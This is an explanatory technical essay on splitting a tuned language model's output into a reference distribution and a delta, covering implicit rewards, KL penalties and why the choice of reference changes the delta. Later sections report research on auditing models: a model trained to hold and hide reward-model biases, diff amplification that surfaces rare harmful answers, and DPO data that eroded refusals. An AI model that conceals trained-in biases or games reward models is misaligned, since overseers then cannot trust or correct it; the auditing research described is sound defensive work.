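# How the choice of reference distribution shapes prior-plus-delta decompositions of language model outputs

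## How a tuned model's output is split into a reference and a delta

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Broadly, developers first train it to predict an enormous body of writing, then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A prior-plus-delta decomposition writes the output of the adjusted model, called the tuned model, as the sum of a reference and a delta. The reference is the output of another distribution, usually the same model before the adjustment. The delta is the difference between the tuned model's output and the reference. Some readers also treat the two parts as separate forces at work in the model, one left over from the prediction phase and one added by the adjustment.

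### Logits and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a vocabulary had three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

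The rest of the algebra is easier in logarithms. The log-probability of a token, as Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, writes it, is its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The subtracted number is the same for every token at a given position, so logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant shift. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, doesn't change any probability.

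To generate an answer, the model computes a distribution over the next token, the program selects a token from it and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. A delta can therefore be defined for a single token or for a whole answer.

### The order of training

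Training starts from random weights, when the model's predictions carry no information about language. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, producing the base model. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains next-token prediction on example answers. Preference tuning, reinforcement learning or both then follow. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

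Real pipelines don't always separate the base model cleanly from post-training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and they released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from along the way. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens of selected material in a stage called midtraining, and then added 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle, all before SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The team deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so the Olmo 3 base model is already not purely a predictor of found text. Papers also differ on where the base ends. *Olmo 3* puts SFT after the base model, while *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026),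 a study of the energy that went into the same models, counts one round of SFT as part of the "shared base" from which the variants branch.

### The additive identity

For every token in the vocabulary,

tuned logit = base logit + (tuned logit − base logit)

This is true only because the base logit cancels, so it holds for any two models with a shared vocabulary, even unrelated ones. Models that tokenize text differently can also be given a shared vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, do this by converting them into models that predict single bytes. By convention, the delta is the difference in log-probabilities. Using log-probabilities instead of logits changes the bracket only by a constant at each position, which does not affect the softmax.

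In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report a case small enough to work by hand. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned model, an unfinished message from a user who is tossing a coin. The user asks the model to calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, and to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. The tuned model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50% across many variants of the test.

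After the remaining 11% is dropped and the rest rescaled, the tuned model's probabilities are about 0.989 for heads and 0.011 for tails. If the reference is exactly 50/50, the delta in natural logarithms is about +0.68 for heads and −3.80 for tails. The difference, 4.48, is the logarithm of 88, so the delta changes even odds to 88 to 1 in favor of heads.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call the same quantity the "behavior delta" and add it to the log-probabilities of a larger base model. In their example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small base model puts high probability on his year of birth as well as on two cities. Its tuned version answers only with cities, but does not identify the correct one. The delta between the two models therefore favors answering with a place but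 carries no information about which place is correct.

### The same delta as a reward

A result from reinforcement learning gives the delta a second description. Suppose a developer has a reward function r(x,y), which assigns a number to each answer y to a prompt x, and wants a model p that scores well without moving far from a reference q. The usual device is a KL penalty. The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)] over answers drawn from p, and the developer charges the model β times that amount. For a given prompt, the best p maximizes

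E[r(x,y)] − β KL(p ‖ q)

where E is the average over answers drawn from p. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, works through the solution line by line. Putting both terms under one average turns the objective into

−β E[ log( p(y|x) / ( q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator of the fraction is almost a probability distribution. It fails only because it need not sum to one, so divide it by its sum over all answers, Z(x) = Σ q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and call the result t. The objective is now

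−β KL(p ‖ t) + β log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is p = t, or

p(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and notes that the training keeps the base policy and tilts it exponentially by the reward. The smaller the coefficient β, the steeper the tilt and the further the model can move from the reference for a small gain in reward. Dymetman traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, and observes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

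Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the implicit reward:

r(x,y) = β log[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

This is β times the delta, plus an amount that depends on the prompt but not the answer. That amount cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO relies on this cancellation because computing Z(x) by summing over every possible answer is infeasible. In the coin example, the implicit reward for "heads" exceeds the one for "tails" by 4.48β, which is 0.45 if β is 0.1 and 4.48 if β is 1. The two sets of probabilities don't determine β, so they determine the reward difference only up to a scale factor.

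The formula can be used in two ways. A developer can start with a reference and a reward and train towards p, or someone can start with an existing p and compute the reward that would have made it optimal. The second calculation works with references other than the base model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it also works for any tuned model, however its developers trained it. An implicit reward is therefore no evidence that training maximized a reward under a penalty. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, dropped the KL term from the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, as is now common, because its absence allows freer updates. Anyone can still compute an implicit reward for the resulting models against their base model. That reward would correctly describe how the two distributions differ, but not the training objective.

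### Prior and evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the forward formula as Bayes' rule. The reference q is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal p is the posterior. In an appendix, they make this literal for the case where the reward is zero or negative and β is 1. There exp(r) lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability of some event given the text. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then by Bayes' rule the KL-penalty optimum is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

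Korbak and colleagues defend this reading mainly by arguing that it explains why the penalty is needed. With reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the target is an updated version of the original distribution and keeps much of its variety. They concede that the reading leaves some results unexplained, such as other researchers' finding that expected reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. A real network may also be unable to match the posterior, which is only a target.

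People don't regard evidence as having goals, and a forecaster who revises the chance of rain after reading a barometer has not started to want rain.

### From two terms to two drives

Readers can easily take the same formula to describe two motives in the model. One factor is what the model would have written anyway, and the other contains a reward, which is something agents pursue. Mitchell and colleagues go partway toward this reading by giving each term a source. They write that the base log-probabilities contain knowledge from pretraining and the delta contains the capabilities that fine-tuning added. They are describing knowledge and capabilities, not motives, but once each term has its own origin, readers can easily give each its own aim too, and treat the delta as a second motive that acts alongside the reference.

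A well-known cartoon has the same two-layer structure. In December 2022, a month after the launch of ChatGPT, a user called TetraspaceWest drew the base model GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from the fiction of H. P. Lovecraft, and drew GPT-3 after reinforcement learning from human feedback as the same monster holding up a small smiley mask. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* describes a February 2023 version that labelled the stages of training, with pretraining as the monster, SFT as a human face and reinforcement learning as the smiley. The cartoon places the hidden motive in what pretraining left, whereas the delta reading also attributes a separate motive to post-training. In March 2023 a LessWrong user, Robert_AIZI, objected to the cartoon by asking what evidence there was of a real identity behind the masks rather than just more masks.

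Marks and colleagues describe several views of where a tuned model's goals reside. On the masked-shoggoth view, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant to serve them. On the operating-system view, the network only simulates characters, and any goals belong to the simulated assistant. A "router" view falls between these two, and holds that post-training might build a crude mechanism for switching between characters. A mechanism that always switched to whichever character kept the user talking would amount to a drive towards engagement, even if no single character had that goal. All of these could produce the same probabilities, and therefore the same delta against any given reference, so the delta can't be used to determine which view is correct.

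A delta is a list of differences for each context. Calling it a drive therefore implies that something in the model produces those differences, persists from one context to the next, and pushes towards an outcome. The subtraction does not support these claims by itself. The strongest version of them would match Marks and colleagues' rough definition of agency, which combines preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and behavior that brings the preferred states about. A model tuned to open every answer with the same greeting would have a large delta on the first few tokens, but there would be no reason to think it was pursuing a goal.

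Marks and colleagues repeated the coin test with five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and five that it disprefers, using every pairing and swapping the sides of the coin, for a total of 50 prompts. The tuned model gave substantially higher probability to whichever side led to the preferred task, so a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the result. The network may have taken on the assistant's preferences, in which case it would have a drive of its own. But the same pattern could arise without such a drive if the network learned to predict stories in which things go the assistant's way, or if the assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

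Other researchers look for the difference inside the network. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compared the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after chat tuning. One method found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the tuned model, but most were present in both models at different strengths. A second method, trained directly on the difference between the two sets of activations, did much better. When the researchers added its reconstruction of that difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the tuned model's remaining layers, they closed 88% of the gap to the tuned model's real output. This is decent evidence that chat tuning leaves an identifiable trace inside the model, though that trace is again measured by subtracting the base model.

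In the coin test, the 88% and the 1% depend only on the tuned model, but the +0.68 and the −3.80 also depend on the 50/50 reference. If the reference had been a checkpoint from partway through post-training that already leaned towards "heads", there would have been a smaller gap to explain. If the delta is supposed to be a drive that belongs to the tuned model, what makes one reference the right one to subtract?

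## Why any reference fits, and what changes with it

Any reference distribution that gives every possible token some probability splits the tuned model's output exactly into a prior and a delta, and for each such reference there is a reward that would make the tuned model the best policy. The algebra alone therefore can't determine which reference to use. The delta changes with the reference, and so does the motive a reader might see in it.

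### The proof

Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives to y, which can be a token or a whole answer. Let q be the reference. The delta is log p(y) − log q(y), so

q(y) exp(delta(y)) = q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = p(y)

The tuned distribution is therefore the reference reweighted by the exponential of the delta. The normalizing sum Z is 1 here because the reweighted values are the tuned model's probabilities, which add up to one. The reweighting requires only that q(y) is not zero, so q can come from the same training run, another company's model or a table of random numbers.

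For the second part, set the reward to β times the delta and let any policy s compete for it. Under the KL penalty, s scores

E[β log(p(y)/q(y))] − β E[log(s(y)/q(y))] = −β E[log(s(y)/p(y))] = −β KL(s ‖ p)

where E is the average over answers drawn from s. This score is zero when s equals p and negative for every other policy, so the tuned model is the only optimum. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give this argument and add that a constant for each prompt can go into the reward without changing the result.

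The reference drops out in the middle of that line. The penalty contains −log q(y), so it is large for any policy that favors an answer that is rare under q. The implicit reward contains the same −log q(y) with the opposite effect on the score, so the two terms cancel exactly. A different reference changes both terms by the same amount.

Yamashita and colleagues train models to write programs that must pass several tests. A program that passes the first two tests ranks above one that passes only the first, but neither is comparable with a program that passes only the third. Their method leaves such pairs unranked and does not add the passes into a total reward. The trained model still has an implicit reward, which is a single number for each program, so all three become comparable. Some of these comparisons therefore correspond to no judgment in the training feedback.

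*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) states that, for any pair of models, the second can be treated under mild conditions as the first fine-tuned on some reward. That reward is a multiple of the log-ratio between the two models, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. (The paper gives the multiple as β, but it should be 1/β, because a larger β in its notation weakens the penalty for moving away from the first model.) The paper applies this result to models from the Llama and Gemma families, neither of which descends from the other. The result also holds if the two models are swapped. Swapping reverses the sign of the delta, so the base model becomes the optimum for the opposite reward, with the tuned model as its reference, although nobody trained it that way.

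### The rule for changing the reference

To move from one reference to another, add and subtract the logarithm of the old one:

new delta = old delta + log q_old − log q_new

The correction doesn't depend on the tuned model, so swapping references adds the same correction to every tuned model's delta.

Suppose a prompt calls for one word about a film, and the only possible answers are "great", "fine", "dull" and "awful". The tuned model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, a delta of +1 means the tuned model gives a word twice the reference's probability, and −1 means half.

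| Reference | Its probabilities for great, fine, dull, awful | Delta for great, fine, dull, awful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | +2, +1, −1, −2 |
| Checkpoint | 1/4, 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 | +1, −1, 0, 0 |
| Uniform | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | +1, 0, −1, −1 |
| Unrelated model | 1/2, 1/8, 1/4, 1/8 | 0, +1, −1, 0 |

Against the base model, the delta looks like a drive to be positive. It raises both positive words and lowers both negative ones, and the strongest words move furthest. Against the checkpoint, it looks like a drive towards enthusiasm over faint praise, since "great" doubles, "fine" halves and the negative words don't move. Against the uniform reference, it looks like a liking for "great" and an aversion to both negative words, with "fine" neutral. Against the unrelated model, it looks like a preference for mild approval over mild disapproval, and the strongest words don't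 move.

The delta for "fine" is +1, −1, 0 and +1 under the four references, although the tuned model gives the word a probability of 1/4 in every case. The delta therefore can't measure a motive of the tuned model, because the model would have to be drawn to the word, averse to it and indifferent to it at the same time.

The rule gives the same numbers. The correction for going from the base model to the checkpoint is (−1, −2, +1, +2), and adding it to (+2, +1, −1, −2) gives (+1, −1, 0, 0).

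The sign of a reward means little, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all four words leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the differences between words also change with the reference, and no constant can remove that change. The delta for "great" exceeds the delta for "fine" by 1 against the base model and the uniform distribution, and by 2 against the checkpoint, but it is 1 lower against the unrelated model.

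The optimum is also easy to check. With the base model as the reference, β set to 1 and the delta as the reward, a policy that always answers "great" gets a reward of 2. Its penalty is 3 because the base model gives that word a probability of only 1/8, so it scores −1. A policy that stays at the base model has no penalty, but its average reward, and therefore its score, is −0.875. The tuned model's reward and penalty cancel, so it scores 0, and the proof shows that no policy can score higher. The tuned model also has the highest possible score, again 0, with each of the other three references and its own delta, although the four references are not all at the same KL distance from it.

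Applying a delta to a different reference changes its effect. If we reweight the checkpoint by the delta computed against the base model, the probabilities are about 47.8%, 47.8%, 3.0% and 1.5%. "Great" and "fine" now tie, whereas the tuned model gives "great" twice the probability of "fine". Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) make the general point in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that the reference and the reward jointly determine the best policy.

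### How much freedom the reference leaves

The table lists four references, but the choice is almost unlimited, and so is the number of possible deltas for a tuned model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, treats two rewards as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. It proves that, for a fixed reference and β, each class of equivalent rewards corresponds to exactly one model.

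The same algebra works the other way around. Hold the tuned model fixed, choose any finite reward r over the four words, and build the reference

q(y) = p(y) exp(−r(y)/β) / Σ p(y′) exp(−r(y′)/β)

Reweighting this q by exp(r/β) gives back p, so the tuned model is the optimum for the chosen reward. For example, someone who wants to show that the film reviewer above has a drive to say "awful" can choose the reference (8/15, 4/15, 2/15, 1/15), which makes the delta about +0.91 for "awful" and −0.09 for each of the other words. Nobody would have an independent reason to pick that reference, but the proof applies to it as much as to the base model, so the fit can't justify choosing one reference over another.

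Researchers who infer rewards from behavior face the same problem. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to recover an expert policy's reward from its demonstrations, using a method that needs a reference policy. In one test on simulated bodies, they kept the demonstrations and training settings the same and tried two references, a uniform distribution over the allowed actions and a bell-shaped distribution from a freshly initialized network that they never fitted to the demonstrations.

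The uniform reference led to better performance on a walking task and on a swimming task, where the average return was about 285 against 208 with the bell-shaped reference. The bell-shaped reference led to better performance on a hopping task, with 3,868 against 3,414. The method draws the actions for part of its calculation from the reference, so these figures also reflect estimation error and don't measure how much the rewards themselves changed. Chen and colleagues also state the general principle that, without further assumptions, demonstrations alone do not uniquely separate an unknown reference from the reward.

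Han and colleagues write that reward differences between two answers to the same prompt are identifiable, which may sound like a contradiction. Their formula for the difference is

β log[ p(y)q(y′) / ( p(y′)q(y) ) ]

and the reference is in it twice. In their setting a developer has chosen the reference before collecting any preferences, so q is known. Someone who has only the finished model, and wants to know what it is after, doesn't have that information.

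### What survives a change of reference

The tuned distribution doesn't depend on the reference, and neither does anything we can compute from it alone. "Great" is the most likely word and "fine" is half as likely, whichever row of the table we use.

The difference between two tuned models' deltas is also stable, provided both deltas use the same reference. Subtracting one from the other gives

(log p₁ − log q) − (log p₂ − log q) = log p₁ − log p₂

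Suppose a second tuned model gives the four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its delta is (0, +2, 0, −2) against the base model and (−1, +1, 0, −1) against the uniform distribution. Subtracting it from the first model's delta gives (+2, −1, −1, 0) in both cases, so the first model leans further towards "great" than the second does with either reference. This difference is the first model's delta with the second model as the reference, so it describes how the two models compare.

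Deltas for successive stages of training always add up to the total delta. The log-probabilities change by (+1, +2, −1, −2) from the base model to the checkpoint and by (+1, −1, 0, 0) from the checkpoint to the tuned model. These sum to (+2, +1, −1, −2), the tuned model's delta against the base model. The word "fine" gained 2 in the first stage and lost 1 in the second, which the total of +1 doesn't show.

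*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) applies this addition to training a model that handles both images and text. Training has easy, medium and hard stages, each using the previous stage's model as its new reference. If every stage reaches its optimum with the same β, the final model is the base model reweighted by exp(summed rewards / β). Real training may miss those optima, and then the intended rewards no longer add up to the total change from the base model to the final one. The measured deltas still add up to that change because the intermediate log-probabilities cancel.

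Because of this cancellation, we also can't use the sum to confirm that a stage was real. If we replace the checkpoint with the unrelated model, the change from the base model to it is (+2, 0, 0, −2), and the change from it to the tuned model is (0, +1, −1, 0). The total is still (+2, +1, −1, −2), although the tuned model never passed through the unrelated one.

Ranking the words by delta gives a different order for each reference. Against the base model, the order is "great", "fine", "dull", "awful". Against the checkpoint, "great" still leads, but "fine" drops to last place, behind "dull" and "awful", which the tuned model uses half as often. Against the unrelated model, "fine" comes first, "great" and "awful" tie for second, and "dull" is last.

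The delta ranks one answer above another exactly when the tuned model gives the first higher odds against the second than the reference does. The tuned model favors "great" over "fine" by 2 to 1. The first three references give "great" lower odds than that, so the delta ranks it higher, but the unrelated model gives it odds of 4 to 1, which puts "fine" on top. A list of the answers that tuning promoted most therefore depends on the reference as well as the tuned model, because it shows where their odds differ most.

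### Limits of the identity

The first limit is that the reference can't give zero probability to an answer that the tuned model can produce. If the checkpoint had given "awful" a probability of zero, no finite reward could have turned it into the tuned model, because zero times any number is zero. Rafailov and colleagues therefore assume that the reference gives every answer a positive probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a monograph on a family of generative models best known for making images, requires only that the reference give a positive probability to every answer that the policy can produce. If the reference allows an answer that the policy excludes, the delta for that answer is minus infinity.

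A softmax over finite logits never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so this rarely matters for a model's raw output. It matters more when a sampling program discards unlikely tokens, as many do.

Very small probabilities cause a more common problem. A token with a probability of one in a million under the tuned model and one in a billion under the reference has a delta of about +10 in base 2, far larger than any in the table, although neither model is likely to print it. Christian and colleagues found that such junk tokens distorted their raw scores, so they multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for the token. To test this, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favor ten words about authority and tried to recover those words from the change in its output. The weighted score did better than the alternatives they tried. However, the weights are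 always positive, so they can't change a delta's sign, and "fine" would still be positive, negative or neutral depending on the reference.

Both distributions must also cover the same set of outcomes. Models with different vocabularies can split the same word differently. For example, one may have a single token for "freedom" while the other starts the word with "free". Christian and colleagues compare only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Rescaling each model's probabilities to sum to one over these shared tokens shifts every delta by the same amount, so the differences between the tokens' deltas don't change. But the rescaled probabilities no longer cover everything that either model might write next. Hayase and colleagues' conversion to bytes avoids this by giving both models the same small set of outcomes.

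The penalty strength β only rescales the implicit reward, so doubling β doubles the reward and leaves the delta unchanged.

The last limit is that the reward is determined only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 3 to all four deltas against the base model gives rewards of (+5, +4, +2, +1), so even "awful" has a positive reward, and the tuned model is still the optimum. The delta is the only one of these equivalent rewards for which Z is 1. That convention is convenient, but it carries no information about how much reward was at stake. An implicit reward of +2 for an answer to one prompt and +1 for an answer to another therefore doesn't mean that the first answer earned more reward.

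We have even more freedom in assigning reward if we treat each token as a separate action. Let V be any function that assigns a number to each unfinished answer and zero to a finished one. If we add V before each token minus V after it to that token's reward, the additions cancel over a whole answer except for the value at the start. That value depends only on the prompt, so the best policy stays the same. Chen and colleagues face a related ambiguity with their robots, where they have to estimate a separate offset for every state. Even with a fixed reference, a large delta on one token doesn't establish that the reward belongs to that token.

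## The base model or an earlier checkpoint as the reference

A natural choice of reference is an earlier model from the tuned model's own training run. If we subtract the base model, the delta contains everything that post-training changed, while subtracting the checkpoint after SFT leaves only what preference tuning and reinforcement learning changed. The two deltas can have opposite signs for the same word, as they did for "fine" in the film-review example. To find out whether the later training discouraged faint praise there, we have to subtract the SFT checkpoint, because the delta against the base model is still positive.

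### Amplifying a delta

Some effects of training are so rare that testers are unlikely to see them in ordinary samples. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, presents a way to make them more common. At each position in a text, a program computes

amplified logit = tuned logit + α (tuned logit − reference logit)

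where α is a positive number that sets the strength. The program samples a token from the amplified logits, appends it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats.

The formula multiplies the tuned model's probability for each token by (p/q)^α and rescales. The result is the reference distribution reweighted by exp((1+α) · delta). Keeping the implicit reward and dividing the KL penalty by 1+α would give the same next-token distribution.

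The amplified model therefore depends on the reference, even though the tuned model doesn't. With α set to 1 in the film example, amplifying against the base model gives "great", "fine", "dull" and "awful" probabilities of about 77%, 19%, 2% and 1%. Amplifying against the checkpoint gives about 73%, 9%, 9% and 9%. "Dull" and "awful" have a combined probability of 25% in the tuned model. Amplifying against the base model reduces that to under 4%, while amplifying against the checkpoint reduces it only to 18%, so a tester looking for gloomy reviews would see about five times as many when the checkpoint is the reference.

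In its experiments, Goodfire subtracted the model as it stood just before the training under study. One experiment started from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned it on medical advice, some of it bad, and asked it about unrelated matters, such as what to do about an unsatisfactory husband. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Setting α to 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30.

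A second experiment followed OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The single test prompt asked for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before this training and complied about once in 100 samples after it. When the training was 5% complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25. Because the model had barely changed by then, the researchers had to set α to 20.

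That early result was a useful warning but would have been a bad forecast, since the amplified rate was four times the rate at the end of the run. Goodfire says the method is for finding behaviors and overestimates how common they are. The amplified distribution is also an extrapolation that no training run produced. It shows which answers become more common if the change continues in the same direction, but it doesn't establish that anything in the tuned model promotes those answers.

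### Searching a delta for its subject

The delta can also be informative without any sampling. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models over ordinary web text and records the difference between their logits for every token in the vocabulary. The suggested settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. The most frequent tokens summarize the fine-tuning.

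For models fine-tuned on several subjects, Kocher and colleagues also use non-negative matrix factorization to group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. They tested this on a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and about comments in computer code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The delta includes everything the fine-tuning changed, so it contained this incidental formatting as well as the subjects the model was meant to learn.

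A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that researchers had trained to have 52 false biases about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. The researchers had then trained it to hide those biases. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" was near the top of the list, and one bias was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate.

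This is impressive for a method that needs only the models' outputs and no guess about what to look for. But the tokens show only the subject of a bias, not its direction. The fifth token on the list was "Kotlin", a programming language, and the corresponding bias was that reward models penalize a certain feature in Kotlin code. An auditor who saw only the token could have thought the model had learned to favor the language. The tokens also depend on the choice of text. When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, color words appeared, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

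Kocher and colleagues call the subtracted model the "base", meaning whatever model the fine-tuning started from. Subtracting Llama's pretrained base model instead would have added all of Meta's chat training to the delta and probably made the chocolate harder to find.

### A behavior that appeared during DPO

A nearby checkpoint is most clearly useful as the reference when one stage of training undoes part of another. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a case in OLMo 2 7B. The researchers added formatting instructions to harmful requests, such as a 50-word limit on a message spreading false information about a competitor. The SFT checkpoint generally refused these requests, while the DPO checkpoint complied far more often. Both checkpoints refused when the requests had no formatting instruction.

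A comparison with the base model could easily have hidden this. Pretraining doesn't reliably teach a model to refuse, so SFT presumably added refusals and DPO removed some of them. The comparison would show only the net effect of the two stages, as it did for "fine".

The researchers then looked for the training data responsible. They ran the SFT checkpoint on its own refusal of a prompt and on the DPO checkpoint's compliant answer, and took the difference between its average internal activations on the two. Averaging these differences over 150 prompts gave them a direction for the new behavior. They then computed the same difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each of about 378,000 DPO training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. In the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected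 answer refused.

When the researchers removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, the rate of harmful answers fell by 63%. When they kept those pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected labels, the rate fell by 78%, and mathematics performance dropped slightly. Twenty models had generated the answers in the training data, and leaving out answers from the four worst models cut the rate by 84%.

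This work compares answers and activations rather than computing a logit delta, but its subtraction has the same structure. Repeating the training gives much better evidence of a cause than any subtraction can. The work also shows that a change in behavior need not match what the data was meant to teach. In one cluster of harmful prompts, the model had learned to comply even though the associated training pairs rewarded refusal.

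### The case for taking the reference from history

It made sense for Goodfire to restart DPO from the SFT checkpoint because the DPO model had come from there. The main argument for a historical reference is likewise that developers made the tuned model by changing that checkpoint's weights. At the start of the stage, the delta against the starting checkpoint is zero for every answer, so everything in the final delta arose during the stage. With any other reference, such as the uniform distribution or another company's model, some of the delta was already there before the first update.

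The training objective provides a further argument. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, note that the reference in the implicit reward is canonically the model from which training started. In DPO, the loss for one pair of answers is

−log σ( β [delta(preferred) − delta(rejected)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the logarithms are natural. This loss does depend on the choice of reference. Suppose that β is 1 and a person prefers "great" to "fine". The tuned model gives "great" odds of 2 to 1. The base model gives the two words equal odds, so the difference in deltas is log 2, σ is 2/3 and the loss is about 0.41. The checkpoint favors "fine" by 2 to 1, so the difference is log 4, σ is 4/5 and the loss is about 0.22. Another training step on this pair would therefore push harder with the base model as the reference than with the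 checkpoint.

The additive identity holds for every reference, but a developer who had used a different reference in the loss would have ended up with a different model. On this view, the reference in the loss is privileged because it helped cause the tuned model's output.

However, the two arguments don't always support the same reference. The reference model in the DPO loss is usually the SFT checkpoint, so the loss doesn't support subtracting the base model. The causal argument does, because the tuned model was trained from the base model, but it also supports subtracting any other checkpoint the tuned model was trained from.

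### How far back the history goes

If the base model is the right reference because the later model descends from it, then the network with random weights, the earliest ancestor, qualifies equally well. A delta against that network contains everything the model learned, including its grammar, and few people would describe that delta as a drive.

Current models don't have a clean boundary between training that teaches prediction and training that teaches behavior. This weakens the argument for using the base model as the reference because pretraining ends at a natural boundary. Midtraining for Olmo 3 already included instructions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that midtraining for the earlier OLMo 2 included the training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems widely used as a test.

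Mao and colleagues tested the checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic problems of the same kind. OLMo 2 7B solved 2.5% of them after 3,896 billion tokens of pretraining, and 13.5% after a further 5 billion tokens of midtraining. The learning rate and the rest of the data mixture also changed at this point, so the mathematics data may not account for the whole jump. Still, a delta against "the base model" will include this improvement only if the base was taken before midtraining.

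Another of their experiments raises a deeper problem. They took the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining, and trained both on the same sampled answers with the same rewards. They assigned the rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. When the answers came from the midtraining checkpoint, that checkpoint's accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points on average over 16 runs, while the pretraining checkpoint's rose by 2.9. When the answers came from the pretraining checkpoint, the midtraining checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6. A single run that climbed from 13.5% to 80% accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point gain, so the first comparison is more convincing.

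Mao and colleagues explain the gains by abilities that the model already had but did not fully use. If they are right, a delta depends on both the training and the starting model, and the same training can have a much larger effect on one model than on another. Some of what pretraining left would then become visible only in the delta, so the usual split, which assigns what pretraining left to the reference and what tuning added to the delta, would not hold.

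### Objectives without one fixed reference

If we take the reference from the training objective, we don't have to decide how far back in training to go, because the developer has written a specific reference into the formula. But in some training runs, that reference changes during training.

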